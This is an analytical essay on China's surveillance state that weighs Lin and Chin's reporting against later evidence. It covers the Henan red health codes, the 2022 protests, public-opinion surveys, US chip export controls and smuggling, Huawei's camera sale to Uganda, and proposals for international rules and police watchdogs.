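According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, an official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside Henan and saw a red code when they scanned the city's code from home. One woman in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, had only been planning a trip. Another depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. Officials were evidently selecting people by their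 bank accounts, since no rule about Covid hotspots could have produced that list.

The inquiry blamed Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two officials in the city's epidemic control body. Feng lost his post and Zhang was demoted. Three others received lesser punishments for carrying out the order. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng was also a senior official in the city's political and legal affairs commission. That party body oversees the police and courts, so someone responsible for political order had direct access to a public health tool.

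Lin told Gaslit Nation that officials gave red codes to everyone they expected at the protest, and that those people were taken away at the railway station and quarantined for two weeks. That may have happened to some of them, but it cannot have happened to all 1,317. Most were not in the province, and the codes of the woman in Zhengzhou and her relatives turned green again the same day, after heavy press coverage.

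The coverage and the punishments show that officials could not use the codes however they liked. But the punishments were internal party discipline, even though the privacy law had been in force for seven months. The inquiry also did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer records. Even after the punishments, Feng (2022) reported on 8 July, in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, that some depositors had red codes again. By punishing a few people in Zhengzhou, the authorities could treat the affair as local misconduct, much as they had treated privacy as a problem with companies.

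### Whether Xi had the tools

In their China Leadership Monitor interview of 1 December 2022, Lin and Chin said that "it no longer matters if people disagree with Xi" because he had the technological and political tools to enforce his will. They suggested that this might be why he felt able to keep the zero-Covid policy.

They evidently gave these answers before the large protests of late November. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds gathered in several large cities, and some protesters held up blank sheets of A4 paper. Hendrix (2022), in *Chinese Censorship and Surveillance in a Moment of Unrest*, called the unrest perhaps the most pronounced since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. On 7 December, six days after the interview appeared,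 the government dropped most of its Covid controls, and people no longer had to show a health code in most public places.

The claim was therefore wrong as worded. Xi had the surveillance tools, but they could not make zero-Covid work, and he gave up the policy. The protests' role in that decision is less certain, because the government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and Omicron was spreading despite the lockdowns.

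In January 2023 Chin told CBS News that the party "may have overplayed its hand". By August he was much less hopeful. He told Gaslit Nation that after a brief flurry of resistance, the government had used its surveillance systems to track down participants. He thought the party had more control than ever, and he found it hard to see much resistance.

A narrower version of the December claim still holds. The tools did not let Xi keep an unpopular policy going indefinitely, but they did help the police find people who had protested against it. The authors' wording did not distinguish between these two kinds of power. Lin had put it better in the Chan interview, published a day earlier, when she said that the party wants people to be happy but now has new ways to stay in control when they are not.

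Chin made the most accurate forecast in the same interview. If Xi found a way out of zero-Covid, he said, people might go back to their convenient lives and forget their frustrations. If not, he expected harsher surveillance and more resistance. Xi did end the policy, and the protests stopped. It is hard to say what stopped them, because the police were tracing protesters in the same weeks that the government removed their main grievance. The quiet of 2023 could reflect fear, relief or both.

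### What people tell survey researchers

Surveys, which reach far more people than Lin and Chin could interview, broadly confirm that acceptance was high before the pandemic. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed about 2,200 people in 2018, and roughly 80 per cent approved of social credit. Chin told The China Project that social credit is a patchwork that relies mostly on court blacklists, which can stop people who ignore their debts from buying plane tickets. Foreign readers often imagine it as a single score for every citizen. Someone could approve of the blacklists and still dislike street cameras.

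In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 people in four countries about facial recognition. *Between security and convenience* (2021) analyses the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of the technology, 1,628 of them in China.

| Share of respondents | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
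| Oppose it | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| Accept central government running it | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Accept private companies running it | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

Chinese respondents were the most accepting, but their lead was smaller for government use, which only about half of them accepted. The bottom two rows fit Chin's account of anger directed at companies, since the gap between trust in the state and trust in business is much wider in China than elsewhere. Germans and Britons also preferred the government, though, so Chinese propaganda cannot be the whole explanation. Kostka and her co-authors cite an earlier survey of 6,100 Chinese citizens in which 83 per cent wanted more control over their data and 75 per cent wanted the option of proving their identity without a face scan.

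The surveys give less support to Lin's argument about material need. If poverty kept people from worrying about surveillance, richer people should object more. But Kostka found the strongest approval of social credit among wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents, and in the four-country survey Chinese people with high incomes were more likely to accept facial recognition. Richer city dwellers may get more of the benefits, such as Hangzhou's smoother traffic. However, the four-country survey reached people through phone apps and websites, so it probably missed many of the poorest, the people Lin had in mind.

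Her argument about awareness is better supported, because researchers have tested it by experiment. For *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao told some of 750 students in three regions how the state could use social credit for repression. Support fell by 12 per cent, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief on the study. Telling students that the system helped to keep order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this often. Of 650 state media reports on social credit, only 2.8 per cent contained anything negative.

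Guo and Kostka ran a larger experiment in June and July 2023, after the health codes had ended, surveying 4,507 people in mainland China for *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025). Everyone read about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. Some versions did not mention state control, while others described surveillance or censorship aimed either at the public or at Xiao Zhang personally. Respondents then said how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's position and what they thought of the government's digital policies.

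Reading about state control made people only slightly more angry or afraid, but it greatly reduced positive feelings such as security, and support fell. Reading about surveillance had a stronger effect than reading about censorship, and reading about personal targeting had the strongest. This fits what happened with the health codes, under which cameras and phone records once aimed at criminals could keep anyone off the subway. The changes were largest among people from their late twenties to mid-thirties, the better educated, and those who followed foreign news or had been abroad. With the earlier surveys, this suggests that many educated people approve of surveillance because of what they have been told about it, and may stop approving if they are better informed.

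Respondents were much more critical of Xiao Zhang's situation than of real government policy. Guo and Kostka suggest that people may have hidden their real views, or talked themselves into accepting a system they have to live with.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, offers evidence that people do hide their views. It uses list experiments, in which one group sees several harmless statements and another sees the same list with a sensitive one added. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on the sensitive one. The difference between the group averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. More than 90 per cent of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 per cent.

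Opinions about facial recognition are less dangerous to express than opinions about the party, so the same discount may not apply. After all, almost half of the Chinese respondents in 2019 did not say they accepted government use of the technology. But acceptance in China was only nine percentage points higher than in Britain, so even a much smaller discount would eliminate the difference.

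## Chips, camera exports and rules: what Lin thinks can restrain surveillance

Chin told The China Project that he did not know how much any individual could affect what happens in China. Foreign companies and governments may have more influence, because China's surveillance system has long relied on imported parts. Lin covered this trade for the book, and many of her views on what can restrain surveillance start from it.

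### American parts and American money

Lin told Kaiser Kuo that Western companies wanted to sell to Chinese police from the start. When China held one of its first trade fairs for police equipment, around 2000, Sun Microsystems and Cisco came from Silicon Valley, Nortel from Canada and Siemens from Germany. Sun later sold the police a system that helped them build their first national fingerprint database. Two decades later Chinese companies were building surveillance systems themselves, but with many imported parts. The police contracts that Lin and Chin read specified hard drives made by Seagate or Western Digital and particular Intel and Nvidia chips. The drives store the video, and Chinese companies use the chips to train facial recognition software and run it on large amounts of data.

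In 2018 the two reporters looked at a list of 37 companies that a Chinese industry association had recognised for their work on safe cities. Lin told Barboza that about half had some kind of supply relationship with American companies. Her examples were Qualcomm and two investors, Silver Lake and SoftBank, the second of which is Japanese, so the count seems to mix suppliers with shareholders. It also doesn't show how many of the 37 would have struggled without their American partners.

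Chip suppliers usually argue that their chips have so many uses that they cannot tell who ends up with them. Lin partly agrees. Nvidia originally made its graphics chips for video games, and resellers can move them through third countries. When the US restricted one Nvidia chip in 2022, she searched for it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and found several sellers. Even so, she called this argument "a bit of a cop-out", because a company can at least try to find out who its customers are. She also wanted the US to put more resources into enforcement and make agreements with its allies, since a Chinese company could otherwise buy the same chip through a European middleman.

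Her reply is strongest when the supplier sought the business. She told Barboza that many American companies marketed their chips to Chinese police, and told CBS News that Seagate and Western Digital had optimised some drives for surveillance. A company that does this already knows a lot about its customers. But Nvidia cannot vet the buyer of a single chip on Taobao, so better checks would mostly affect large orders.

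### How SenseTime got round two blacklists

SenseTime, whose showroom prompted the Journal's reporting, is Lin's best example of how sanctions can fail to restrict a company. The US government put its Beijing subsidiary on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. In December 2021, the Treasury put a Hong Kong subsidiary on a separate blacklist that barred Americans from investing in it, and SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong. The company said that only its Beijing subsidiary was on the Entity List, which left its Shanghai subsidiary free to buy Intel and Nvidia chips. SenseTime also said the investment ban did not cover the company that listed the shares, because it was registered in the Cayman Islands.

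Lin told CBS News that SenseTime still had American money in it when it listed. Fidelity, Silver Lake and Qualcomm had all backed it earlier. But the second blacklist had some effect. SenseTime postponed the share sale and then barred American investors from buying the new shares.

Barboza asked Lin why else the US might blacklist companies if the lists were so easy to get round. She said that blacklisting sent a clear political message about Xinjiang, and that the US had not used the Entity List for human rights before the first Trump administration. She told Kuo that it had also changed attitudes in American boardrooms, where directors who used to ask how fast they could expand in China had begun to check their supply chains for links to Xinjiang. Those checks do not necessarily keep equipment from Chinese police.

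The US has since closed much of the gap for the most powerful chips. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send them to anyone in China, whether or not the buyer is on a list, so a Shanghai subsidiary no longer has an advantage over a Beijing one. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*, a law firm's briefing, explains that since November 2023 the requirement has also covered buyers elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in China. These controls don't cover ordinary hard drives and weaker chips, so for those it can still matter which subsidiary is on the list.

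### Whether chip controls slowed Chinese AI

In the CBS News interview, Lin called the effect of the October 2022 controls "a big question mark". By August 2023 she was more confident, and told Gaslit Nation that the controls had "stymied" China's AI development. Chinese companies were rationing the chips they had, buying more on the black market or combining older chips to match the performance of a newer one. She said none of this worked as well or as cheaply as buying American chips, and agreed with the host that innovation had slowed.

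All of these workarounds were plausible in 2023, and at least two have since grown a great deal. Huawei has gone furthest in combining chips. Huang and Qin reported for Dow Jones in September 2025 that its newest systems could link 8,192 or 15,488 of its Ascend chips. Huawei said the smaller system, due in late 2026, would outperform one that Nvidia planned for 2027. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that such techniques and open-source software together let China shrug off the controls (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*).

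Lin's April 2025 remark about the Chinese industry's resilience concerned Huawei's planned 910D chip, which the company saw as a rival to Nvidia's H100, according to Semafor's *Huawei eyes new AI chip to rival Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia had introduced the H100 three years earlier, so the news was also a sign of how far behind Huawei was. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that export controls are working. He is not a neutral judge, because he worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls.

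The black market in chips has grown since January 2023, when Lin said that Chinese companies could still get high-end chips "in very small quantities". Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, refer to reports that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to South-East Asia and China through a company called Megaspeed. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the amount that reached China at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, in which current and former security officials said the ministry had helped companies acquire and smuggle chips.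 If so, buyers may have convincing lies ready for sellers who ask careful questions, which makes Lin's advice to know the customer much harder to follow.

American policy has meanwhile loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review of licence applications. Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must hand over a list of the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. These requirements are close to what Lin had asked for.

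In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules on renting out chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can pay to use one in another country, such as Malaysia, a route that Lin did not mention in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. This equals roughly 750 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already have such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to see its results.

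One way to judge the controls as a whole is to compare Chinese and American AI models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best models that American companies offer to the public. "Stymied" is too strong a word for an industry that close behind. The controls may still have slowed it, because nobody knows how good Kimi would be if Moonshot could buy any chip it liked. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. That suggests that chips do limit Chinese developers, and that the three-month gap depends partly on overseas access that the US is now trying to cut off.

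### Why cameras are harder to stop

None of this shows that the controls have reduced surveillance. Lin told Gaslit Nation that the US wanted to push back against digital surveillance as well as AI weapons, but her evidence of success was about the AI industry in general. Face-matching software is tiny compared with a leading chatbot, and engineers can train a good version on a single server. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police had been buying facial recognition for years before the 2022 controls. Those systems kept working after the rules changed, and 750 H100s would be more than enough to train their replacements.

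The controls might matter more for the most ambitious uses. The University of Oxford's guide described a limit that keeps police from running facial recognition on everyone, and a chip shortage could help preserve it. Searching all of a police force's video at once, or running language models over years of case files, also takes much more computing power than recognising licence plates. But police can use existing Chinese models, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

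Washington also seems to have lost interest in surveillance as a reason for the controls. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it cited national security and American leadership in technology, but not surveillance. For the H200, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists military, military-intelligence and weapons-related uses as prohibited, along with sales to blacklisted companies. A police supplier that isn't blacklisted could therefore fall outside these restrictions.

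### Uganda and the trade in surveillance systems

Lin told Kuo that China also had two reasons to want to sell surveillance systems abroad. One is prestige at home, where state media present each foreign sale as proof that Chinese technology has gone global. This helps the party justify the same system to its own citizens. The other is commercial, because demand for cameras in China would eventually peak and Hikvision and Dahua, the world's biggest camera makers, would need foreign buyers to keep growing. The commercial motive explains more of the trade, since it also accounts for sales to police in France and Germany, where Beijing has little hope of changing how either country is governed.

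The book's main example is Uganda, which Chin reported. Around 2015 Huawei gave President Yoweri Museveni a few cameras as a sample, and not much followed. Then Bobi Wine, a popular singer, began to rally young people against Museveni, who told his security chief to find a system that would give him more political control. A Canadian company also bid. The Chinese ambassador helped Huawei sell its system, and Ugandan police visited Huawei's headquarters in China and saw how the Ministry of Public Security used such equipment. In 2019 the Ugandan police bought a system for $126 million, Chin and Lin wrote in China Leadership Monitor. Huawei later stationed employees at police headquarters to fix problems.

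Museveni said the cameras were for fighting crime, but according to Chin he soon used them to track the opposition and disrupt its campaign. Museveni won the next election, in January 2021, and Chin took this as a sign that the system was effective. The win is poor evidence of that, because Museveni had won every earlier election without Huawei's cameras. Two months before the vote, security forces had also killed dozens of people during protests over Wine's arrest. The government shut down the internet around polling day, and the opposition alleged fraud. The case is much clearer evidence of how the sale came about. Huawei and the Chinese embassy pushed for it, and Museveni was worried and looking for something to buy.

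Chin relied on Sheena Greitens, a scholar at the University of Texas, for the size of the trade. She found that at least 80 countries had imported Chinese surveillance systems by 2020. A country counts once whether it has bought a national network or equipment for a single police station, so the number measures how far the systems have spread but not how much governments use them. American companies export surveillance technology too. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32.

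Lin said she didn't have the answer to the big question of whether Beijing is trying to turn these countries into copies of China. Chin thinks it is not. He told Kuo that Beijing wants the world to accept that a government may use the technology however it likes, just as it has long argued that each government should control the internet within its borders. His evidence is that Chinese sellers offer lessons but do not care how the buyer uses the equipment. An exporter with no political aims would behave in much the same way, so his reading rests more on what Chinese diplomats say than on the sales. Chin and Lin wrote that no other country had come close to copying China, because few have enough trained officials or a central database with a photograph of every adult.

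### A global standard, with China at the table

Lin's most ambitious proposal is an international standard for technologies such as AI cameras. She believes China wants to be a responsible global power and went its own way partly because there were no accepted rules to follow. She told Kuo that the answer is to "get China a seat at the table".

Kuo wasn't optimistic. He said China and the United States, which lead the world by far in the most disruptive technologies, were the two countries communicating least. Another difficulty is that if, as Chin says, China wants every government to be free to use surveillance as it sees fit, it will probably accept only a standard that leaves state security alone, as its own Personal Information Protection Law largely does.

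Events since then support Lin's belief that China will attend, but there is little sign of the standard she wanted. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in 2023, which was mainly about the risks of the most advanced models. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, neither China nor the United States signed. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China. The Prime Minister's Office has said the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. A ban on tracking protesters could in principle come under human oversight, but the British government's concern is that people might lose control of AI, which is a different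 problem from state surveillance.

Chin thinks democracies first have to agree among themselves. He told CBS News that China has a simple message: these tools make life safer, and everyone should be free to use them. He said there is "no coherent Western vision" to counter it. In 2022 he told Kuo that the European Union was about to ban governments from real-time surveillance, but the AI Act it adopted in 2024 is weaker. Since February 2025 the act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

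The Act is more lenient about searching recorded video, which it allows under rules for "high-risk" systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of those rules. Yet police can do a great deal with records alone, so a ban on live facial recognition would not have stopped Chinese police from tracing protesters in late 2022.

American practice is still as divided as Chin found it. Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition. Virginia and New Orleans loosened local bans in 2022, and since 2025 immigration officers have used a phone app to identify people by scanning their faces in the street. Chin also worried about data that the police do not collect themselves. He told Kuo that in a state that bans abortion, police can ask Google who has searched for information about it, or buy data from brokers about who has visited a clinic.

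### Watchdogs, questions and the press

Lin's other proposals apply within a single country. She told Gaslit Nation that the ideal would be a watchdog, independent of the police, that asked them every year how they were using their systems and whether the systems worked. The second question would be useful in Hangzhou, where most of the success figures come from the people in charge. But a watchdog also needs the power to stop deployments. Britain has had a surveillance camera commissioner since 2012 who can advise and report but cannot forbid a deployment, and British police have greatly expanded their use of live facial recognition.

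Where there is no watchdog, Lin wants citizens to ask why a camera is there, how long the police keep the data and what rights people have. She thinks the police are more careful when they know people are paying attention. Her example is Singapore, where she noticed more and more cameras in the subway and on the roads after she moved back. During the pandemic, people there had to scan their phones to enter places such as shopping centres. The scheme was for public health, but Lin said the police had used its data "to solve a murder", and that this became public only after an opposition politician asked about it in parliament.

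The government confirmed in early 2021 that police had used contact-tracing data in a murder inquiry, but that does not mean the data solved the case, and Lin did not explain how they had helped. Parliament then passed a law restricting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder. The questions therefore led to a public limit on police powers, which the depositors in Henan never got, but the law also approved the use that people had complained about.

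Lin also asks people to support a free press and democratic institutions, advice that readers in China can hardly follow. Foreign reporting may still help them. Chin told Gaslit Nation that the camps in Xinjiang had looked permanent when he filmed one, and he believes international attention is part of why the authorities began to close some of them in 2019. He admitted that nobody can know what would have happened without it. His interviews with dissidents gave him stronger evidence. Several said they knew from inside prison when foreign journalists were writing about them, because the food got better or someone brought them a softer pillow.
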